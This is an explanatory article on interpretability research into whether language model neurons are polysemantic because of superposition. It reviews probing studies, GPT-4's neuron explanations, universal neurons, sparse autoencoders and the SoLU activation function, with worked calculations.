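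Researchers tested whether the models used these neurons by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, probably because other neurons carry much of the same information.

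This mix of shared and dedicated neurons resembles the one in the toy networks where important features had their own neurons and less important features shared them. The language of a passage affects the prediction of almost every token, so that feature may be important enough to have its own neuron.

The evidence that these neurons are monosemantic is weaker than the evidence that the phrase neurons are mixed, because a few clear examples can show that a neuron responds to unrelated things, but no sample of text can rule out a rare additional feature. The French neuron also responded to French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not activate on comments. These may be sensible boundaries for the model's own features, even though they don't match the researchers' labels.

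### More parameters, fewer neurons per feature

Gurnee and colleagues also reduced k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1 and compared the results across models. On average, larger models represented the properties with fewer neurons. This trend was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The representation of parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, and the smallest models represented some of the simplest features of the text with fewer neurons than larger models did.

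They suggest that two opposing processes are at work. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, so a probe for one of those features needs fewer neurons. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons.

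The number of neurons a probe needs therefore does not measure superposition. The models also came from a single family and had the same training data, so the trend may depend partly on how EleutherAI built them.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

Probing can only find properties that someone has thought to test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, without choosing the properties first. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

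GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which means they account for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

The other 98% were not necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron could represent one property that GPT-4 failed to notice or that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores improved when it revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on how well a 2023 model could explain neurons, as well as on the neurons themselves.

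High scores were also less reliable than they seemed. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested each explanation in two ways. The first test checked whether the neuron responded to all text that refers to the concept named in the explanation, and to no other text. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

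Short explanations of what a neuron responds to can also miss its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences.

### The same neurons in separately trained models

A neuron with a clear and useful meaning might also appear in other models with the same architecture and training data. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

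Some correlation would appear even if the neurons had no special meaning. As a baseline, the researchers mixed the other model's neurons with a random matrix and again found the strongest correlation. A neuron's excess correlation is

average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if this number was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The proportion was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

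Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens that began with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous position, to plurals, or to places in Canada. Before the activation function, their values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect if each neuron responds to a specific feature. The values of the other neurons roughly followed a normal distribution. This fits the idea that those neurons mix many features but doesn't prove it, because a sum of many small, unrelated contributions would also be roughly normally distributed.

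*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, tracked five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. Removing these neurons significantly increased the loss, so the models rely on them.

The 2024 study treats the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a model's behavior. The correlations alone can't support that conclusion. One model might have a single neuron for sport while another has separate neurons for football and hockey. All three could be monosemantic and still fall below the correlation threshold.

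Universal neurons may not be fully monosemantic either. They include many near duplicates, such as the 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text, but very few of these have nearly identical weights. This may be because they respond to the same common feature but also to different sets of rare ones.

GPT-2's universal neurons also cast doubt on another piece of evidence from the Pythia study. Neurons in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers tended to have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases. The researchers took this as a sign of heavy superposition, because a simple design for packing many phrases needs large weights to separate them and a negative bias to remove false signals. But GPT-2's universal neurons also had unusually large weights and negative biases for their layers, though they seem mostly monosemantic. The single-feature neurons in the toy networks of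 Jermyn and colleagues had negative biases too. We therefore can't use this combination of weights and biases to tell packed neurons from dedicated ones.

Some neurons made more sense when the researchers looked at their effect on the model's next-token predictions. One neuron lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Such neurons were more active when the next token was of the kind they suppressed, perhaps because they corrected the model's confidence when a year was plausible but uncertain. The words that activated this neuron might seem unrelated to someone who looked only at them, even though the neuron has one effect.

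### Rotating two features by 45 degrees

Neurons that really do respond to several features aren't always a sign of superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, rotated features can mix neurons without any packing. Suppose feature 1 is "this text is in French" and feature 2 is "this text is about cooking". With a neuron for each, the activations are simply f₁ and f₂. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the neurons instead compute

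h₁ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

h₂ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both neurons now depend on both features, but the feature directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still at right angles. A later layer can recover the features exactly:

f₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

f₂ = −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

A rotated code for two features in two dimensions has no interference. Olah calls a rotated code a "trivial" kind of distributed representation because rotation doesn't change the geometry.

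In an MLP layer, the activation function complicates this example. The table gives the two neurons' values before and after a ReLU.

| Active features | Before ReLU: h₁, h₂ | After ReLU: h₁, h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Cooking | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0.71 |
| Both | 0, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 |

The ReLU removes the negative value, so neuron 1 responds only to French and neuron 2 responds to both features. When only one feature is active, a later layer can still read it correctly by computing 1.41h₁ for French and 1.41(h₂ − h₁) for cooking. When both are active, these readings are 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. A positive bias of 0.71 on neuron 1 would prevent the error, but the neuron would then behave linearly on these inputs.

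Training therefore favors aligning features with neurons, but only weakly when the features are sparse. The squared error is 2 when both features are active, so it averages 0.0002 if they are independent and each is active with probability p = 0.01. Training may do little to remove the rotation. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so they could implement the rotated code without this error.

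The 2023 probing study tested for a more general rotation, in which the model places its features along arbitrary directions. For each compound word, the researchers compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best directions from a random mixture of the layer's neurons. Under such a rotation, the single neurons should have had no advantage, but they were better predictors.

That result doesn't rule out rotations among a few neurons. In the example, each neuron overlaps with each feature by 0.71, while a random direction in a layer of 2,048 neurons would typically overlap with a feature by about 0.02. Neurons can therefore align with features much more closely than random directions do, even when their features are mixed in pairs.

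### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

Olah's distinction between composition and superposition raises a different problem for probes. A probe may need several neurons even when none of them responds to unrelated things. In a code with one neuron for each combination of shape and color, a probe can detect red by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although each neuron is monosemantic and the code has no separate feature for red.

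When Gurnee and colleagues probed for athletes, they found several neurons that each responded to athletes from a different sport, so a probe for athletes in general needed all of them. On a wider range of text, most of these neurons responded to anything about their sport, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete.

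Superposition is harder to identify when a feature combines several properties. The models also had neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person was alive, so a probe for living female soccer players could succeed by combining these with a soccer neuron. All three neurons would be active together, just as they would be if they jointly represented a single feature in superposition. Examining each neuron on other text can distinguish the two cases. A soccer neuron should keep responding to soccer, whereas the neurons for "social security" responded to many unrelated phrases, so composition is a poor explanation for the compound-word neurons.

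A calculation may also require neurons that mix its inputs. To multiply x by y, for example, a layer can use

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight-line segments, so a neuron that contributes to the left-hand square responds when either x or y is large. Someone who varied one input at a time would call this neuron polysemantic, but the calculation has only two inputs, and the network doesn't need to pack several features into one neuron. As in the quadrant example, the neuron would count as monosemantic if x + y were treated as the feature.

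The inputs that activate a neuron may sometimes seem unrelated only because the observer doesn't know the feature they share. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both when the gas warmed up and when it mixed with a different gas. Those two events would seem unrelated to anyone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

A model could also store information without feature directions. It might memorise a long list by using neurons together like the digits of a binary number, so that no single neuron had a meaning. Theoretical constructions of this kind often need weights too precise for ordinary training to produce. Since probes and interventions along single directions often work, most of what researchers have found so far probably isn't stored this way.

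Explanations based on unfamiliar concepts or useful calculations are most convincing when a neuron's inputs have some hidden connection. It's hard to see one between "prime factors" and "International Coven". Packing explains such combinations well, but so does the incidental mixing that Lecomte and colleagues found in networks with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". It also defines polysemanticity more strictly, requiring that changing a neuron's activation affect the model's behavior on both concepts the neuron responds to. A list of phrases that activate a neuron doesn't meet that standard.

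Shi and colleagues also note that no one has measured how much of the mixing each cause accounts for in trained models. Superposition is a claim about how many features a whole layer represents, so researchers can't measure its share by examining more neurons one at a time. They would have to find the layer's features, including any spread across many neurons.

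## Are there features that lie across many neurons?

Yes, at least in the sense that researchers have found many directions that each respond to one recognisable property and don't match any single neuron. Showing that a layer has more of these features than neurons is harder, because the method that finds the directions also finds interpretable ones even where features don't outnumber neurons.

The best-known search is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic. It studied a one-block transformer trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The model's MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. One of the MLP neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a web server).

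Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons were polysemantic even when only one could be active. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and each text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. They therefore left the model as it was and looked for features in its activations after training.

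### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If h is the vector of 512 neuron activations at one token, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The vector b_d is a learned baseline, which the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each row of W_e detects one pattern in what remains, and the matching entry of b_e sets how strong the pattern must be to get through the ReLU. The vector f has 4,096 entries in the version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. Each column of W_d is a vector of length 1, and the autoencoder adds up these columns, weighted by the entries of f. Bricken and colleagues call these entries features, but many researchers now call them latents, which leaves open whether the model itself represents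 the same things.

Training minimizes the average of

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The right-hand term penalizes the total activation of the latents, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the layer by giving each neuron its own latent. The penalty discourages this for any feature that involves several neurons. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to each of four neurons. Four single-neuron latents would need a total activation of 2, whereas one latent whose direction has an entry of 0.5 for each of those neurons would need an activation of only 1. The columns must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

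The researchers trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors, since more data seemed to make the latents sharper. Some latents stopped activating during training, so at four points the researchers reset them to point towards activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. After training, 168 of the 4,096 latents were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million. Excluding both groups leaves 3,636 latents, about seven times the number of neurons.

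More powerful algorithms for finding sparse codes exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the model itself couldn't access. An autoencoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as that layer at separating overlapping features.

### A latent for Arabic script

The researchers examined four latents in detail, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They chose these because a simple program can recognise such text and check what each latent responds to.

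Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. Only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script when the latent is barely active, but 98% are when its activation is above 5. Strong activations have the largest effect on the model's predictions, so errors at weak activations matter less.

The latent also misses some Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script. It doesn't respond to some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different latent is active in exactly those places. The model splits many Arabic letters into two tokens. The main latent typically responds only to the second, while another responds to the first.

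To see how the latent affects the output, the researchers multiplied its direction by W_out and by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. Most tokens' scores barely changed, but a separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of them had large increases. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting some punctuation. They also prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The continuation changed from numbers to text that matched the latent.

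No single neuron represents Arabic as the latent does. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and it had just one. One neuron's activations match the latent's most closely, but that neuron responds to several non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for a small part of its activity. The latent's direction has entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons. The three entries with the largest magnitude are negative, so the latent partly represents low activation in those neurons.

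Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they rarely appear together. But the neuron might also be monosemantic, meaning "this text is not in English", while other neurons narrow down the language. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is harder to explain this way.

The other three latents gave similar results. For example, the neuron closest to the base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

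### How readable are the other latents?

To test latents they hadn't picked out, the researchers had one of their team, Adam Jermyn, rate 162 randomly sampled latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn read examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many mixed neurons look monosemantic in the examples that activate them most strongly. Jermyn scored each latent or neuron out of 14, based on how confident and specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the latent or neuron and the tokens it made more likely.

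The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn, who worked on the project and was the only rater, couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. The 2026 dispute over reading neurons directly was partly about what this result means. The latents were also less consistent at low activations, perhaps because their directions are slightly wrong.

In a larger test, Anthropic's language model Claude explained latents and neurons and used the explanations to predict their activations, as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2 XL. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

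Readable latents might still miss much of what the layer does. To check this, the researchers ran the model with ĥ in place of h and measured

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with ĥ − normal loss) / (loss with h set to zero − normal loss)

The result was 79% for the autoencoder with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one with 131,072. These figures probably overstate how well the autoencoders work, because setting the whole layer to zero does unusual damage. The researchers report that training a new transformer with a small MLP layer recovers a similarly high percentage.

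They also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, along with its own autoencoder. They then matched each latent in the first model with the one in the second whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. The Arabic latent's match had a correlation of 0.91. The latents therefore depend less than the neurons do on the randomness of a particular training run, though both models learned from the same text.

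Nanda obtained similar results with a one-layer GELU model in a replication published with the paper. About 4% of the latents' directions were close to a single neuron, another 4% were well described by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% involved many. The directions still had some tendency to line up with neurons, as we would expect from a privileged basis.

### Latents split as the dictionary grows

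The list of directions is called a dictionary, and the researchers choose its size in advance. With 512 latents, one responded to all base64 text, and with 4,096, three did. Of these three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to single digits. The token after a single digit is unlikely to start with a digit, because the tokenizer would usually have merged the two digits into one token. The researchers did not understand the third latent until they decoded the text that activated it and found that it responded to base64 encodings of ordinary readable characters.

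Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing had split into narrower ones, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Some latents in a large dictionary combine parts of several latents from a smaller one, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

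The researchers suspect that the model has many similar features with similar directions, and that a small dictionary merges each cluster into one latent. This differs from the simplest toy models, in which features spread out to avoid interference. Related features may have similar directions because they often occur together, or because they need to make the same tokens more likely. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition alone can't explain how the directions are arranged. One researcher who replied to that argument had looked for interesting arrangements in several language models, and they didn't seem to be common.

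Splitting also makes it hard to use the number of latents as evidence of packing. The researchers chose to give the autoencoder more latents than the layer has neurons. As they enlarged the dictionary, they kept finding more and rarer latents, even at a size of 131,072.

### Readable latents in random networks

A latent could be readable because the text has structure, even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Jermyn rated the shuffled model's latents lower than the trained model's. But when Claude predicted activations from its own explanations,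 the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score, because a latent that responds to one token is easy to explain.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in much larger models. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained autoencoders on the residual stream. A language model then explained 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested whether the explanations could be used to identify the tokens that activated each latent. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

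Heap and colleagues say that automatic scores did separate trained from random models in the earlier one-layer experiment. That is true of Claude's test on output tokens, where the shuffled model scored about 50%, but not of its test on activations.

One possible explanation is that a random network preserves sparse structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

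Wx = (WD)z

The sparse list z stays the same, but its entries have new directions. An autoencoder may therefore recover properties, such as "this token is 'file'", that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random MLP layers make their inputs look sparser, but they didn't establish which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

These results show that automatic ratings of activations are weak evidence that a model uses a latent. They don't show that trained models' latents are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models, latents in every layer responded mostly to individual tokens.

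The Arabic latent also increases the probability of Arabic tokens, which would not happen in a random network. The autoencoder received only the layer's activations, with no information about how the model used them, so the match between the latent and its effect must come from the model's own weights.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a different test, training 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations from different starting weights. Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, this stable group largely disappeared, though automatic ratings could still be high.

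Removing stable latents also harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. All these tests used the residual stream, so they support the method but don't show superposition among MLP neurons.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another way to test the method is to prevent an autoencoder from learning properly and check whether its scores fall. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In one version, the directions in W_d stayed at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only its thresholds and the directions could change.

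The table gives their results for one common type of autoencoder. The first score is the fraction of variance the autoencoder reproduced. The second is the accuracy of a probe that used only the best latent for a concept, where guessing would give 0.50. The third measures how well swapping latents changed one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Variance reproduced | One-latent probe | Editing facts |
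| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic ratings were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

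This conclusion is sound, but "random" misdescribes the most successful alternative. A direction w₀ can move to 0.8w₀ + 0.6y, where y is a feature's direction at right angles to w₀, giving it a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically overlap by about 0.02, so this rule leaves a lot of room for learning. The most successful alternative also let the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, train freely. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had automatic ratings above 0.7.

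The fully trained autoencoders still had an advantage. Across models, layers and types of autoencoder, they reproduced significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data with known features, so they could check what the autoencoders had missed. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, even though all four reproduced about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

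That test is difficult because, with 20 active features in 100 random directions, the typical false reading is √(20/100), or about 0.45 of a feature's normal strength. But it shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. We therefore can't infer from the 79% of loss recovered in the one-layer transformer what share of its features the researchers found. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

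### More directions than neurons, without packing

Autoencoders of different sizes also find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in another with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information.

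Larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that their latents could be combinations of simpler ones. The researchers tested this by training another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance. For example, it described a latent for Albert Einstein with a combination that included latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given the simpler latents and had to pick the original from five options, it was right 73% of the time.

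The penalty on total activation helps explain why latents combine properties. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose it uses six perfectly monosemantic neurons, so that a blue square activates the "blue" and "square" neurons at strength 1 each. An autoencoder with six latents could copy the neurons, for a total activation of 2. With nine latents, it could have one for each combination. The direction for "blue square" has an entry of 0.71 for each of the two neurons, so the latent needs an activation of only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better with nine latents, each of which is easy to interpret and lies across two neurons.

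This layer has no superposition, since it represents six features with six neurons. A researcher who counted latents would find nine features, none of which matched a neuron. A larger dictionary would also have a lower loss than one with six latents, so a loss that keeps falling after latents outnumber neurons doesn't establish superposition either. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) studies this problem in a network with two hidden dimensions.

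The same thing could happen with features that vary continuously. A model might represent animals by fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, without having a separate feature for "giraffe". An autoencoder could still have separate latents for giraffes and elephants, because each animal has a distinctive combination of attributes. Or a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, which needs two dimensions, and an autoencoder could have twenty-four latents, one for each hour.

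In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained an autoencoder on artificial data that contained doughnuts, spheres and other curved shapes. No single latent captured a whole shape, but groups of latents could trace one. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 came from a similar region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions changed. They reproduced this effect by placing 20 artificial features in a two-dimensional plane. Different autoencoders could find roughly the same plane but divide it differently.

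Whether these cases count as superposition depends partly on what counts as a feature. If "blue square" is a separate feature, the layer with six neurons represents more features than it has neurons. But it hasn't computed anything new for blue squares, and a later layer would have to combine the two neurons.

Bricken and colleagues considered this problem for the latents that respond to "the" in text about particular subjects. The penalty may have caused the autoencoder to combine a feature for "the" with one for physics. But they think some of the combinations are real, because they are useful to the model. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words that appear in physics. A separate feature for the combination could raise the scores of physics nouns in particular. MLP neurons can also compute such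 a feature, which isn't possible by addition alone.

### Interference in the output

Bricken and colleagues also find evidence for superposition in the small effects that latents have on unrelated tokens. The Arabic latents in the two transformers had closely matching activations, but the correlation between their effects on token scores was only 0.23. Their effects on Arabic tokens were similar, but many of their small effects on other tokens differed. A more extreme pair responded to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, but their other effects appeared random.

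The researchers interpret the small effects as interference that the model would be better off without. That is plausible, but the interference could come from the residual stream, which has only 128 dimensions for the whole vocabulary. Even a perfectly monosemantic neuron would then slightly change the scores of many unrelated tokens.

The position of this MLP layer raises a further doubt. In the toy models, packing didn't help when the readout was linear. This layer is the last in the transformer, and apart from a rescaling step, a matrix converts its output directly to token scores. But a softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and it isn't linear. If a token has a probability of 0.0001, a false signal that raises its score by 0.5 increases the probability only to about 0.00016. Small errors on unlikely tokens therefore do little harm, so the softmax could do what the ReLU did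 in the toy models.

The variety of latents is better evidence that features share neurons. The latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and base64 don't look like combinations of a few common attributes, and all three have counterparts in the second transformer. In a larger dictionary, a series of latents followed part of a standard software licence, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", almost word by word. A layer with only 512 neurons is unlikely to have several that serve only such narrow uses. But to establish that the layer represents more than 512 features, researchers would need a rule for deciding which latents are separate features, and feature splitting makes it difficult to find one.

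### What the latents leave unexplained

Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter pointed out that even a perfect list of latents wouldn't explain the individual neurons. We can use the latents to explain what the layer did with a piece of text, by listing the active properties and their effects on the output. But the explanation for why a particular neuron was active is a long sum over latents that have nothing obvious in common.

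The commenter didn't think this was a serious failing. The rest of the transformer receives only W_out h, the update that the layer adds to the residual stream, so explaining the update is enough to explain the layer's effect. In this model, W_out turns 512 activations into 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output. The autoencoder still has to reproduce them, because its loss weights every dimension equally.

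On this view, it would make more sense to look for features in the update than in the neurons' activations. The view would also make some latents seem less strange. One latent responds to "the", especially in writing about materials science, which seems oddly specific for a small model to detect. Its effect on the output is simpler to describe, since it makes words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely.

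## Does changing width or sparsity make neurons less mixed?

Changing sparsity makes neurons less mixed, at least in small models. Adding width alone reduced mixing in one set of experiments and made little difference in another. These interventions are useful because examining a trained model can show that its neurons are mixed, but not why. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, adding more should reduce it, and forcing a model to separate its features should make its predictions worse.

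### An activation function that penalizes spreading

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in ordinary language models with one that makes neurons compete. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs to the neurons in a layer, the activation of neuron i is

hᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction. When one input is much larger than all the others, its fraction is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. A feature represented by a single neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks.

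SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it predicted only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function made SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers perform like ordinary models within 5% of their size. The LayerNorm shifts the activations to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed size.

The researchers then rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary model and about 60% in the SoLU model. The difference was smaller at 64 layers, where the shares were 33% and 42%.

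LayerNorm makes these results harder to interpret because it undoes much of the shrinking. The table shows this for a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of the same length.

| Input | Activations after SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to one neuron | 3.55 | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| 2 to each of four neurons | 0.44 each | 0.88 | 2.83 |

A spread-out feature can therefore survive as a set of small activations that LayerNorm enlarges again. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they were related to those words. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after LayerNorm than before it, though the sorting was not blind.

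LayerNorm also removes the overall scale of its input, so dropping the denominator from the SoLU formula wouldn't change the model's output. Each neuron would then compute xᵢ · exp(xᵢ), with no competition between neurons. Part of the improvement may therefore come from showing raters the activations before LayerNorm, when spread-out features were still small. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole gain. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the rating method because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations.

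They saw the drop in performance without LayerNorm, and the recovery with it, as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations. Both results fit the idea that a model does worse when it can't spread features over neurons. But they had added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could also explain the recovery.

### Sparse activations with too few neurons

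A more drastic remedy is to let only one neuron in a layer be active at a time, which rules out superposition but, as Bricken and colleagues found, not mixed neurons. Their example with four features and one neuron extends to larger layers. Suppose there are n equally common features, each followed by its own next token, and exactly one of m neurons is active for each feature. The neurons then divide the features into m groups, and the model can only guess among the tokens in the active neuron's group. If group g contains n_g features, the average loss is

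Σ (n_g/n) ln n_g

With 100 features and ten neurons, nine neurons could respond to one feature each and the tenth to the other 91, which would give a loss of 4.10. If every neuron responds to ten features instead, the loss is 2.30, so training favors a layer where every neuron is polysemantic.

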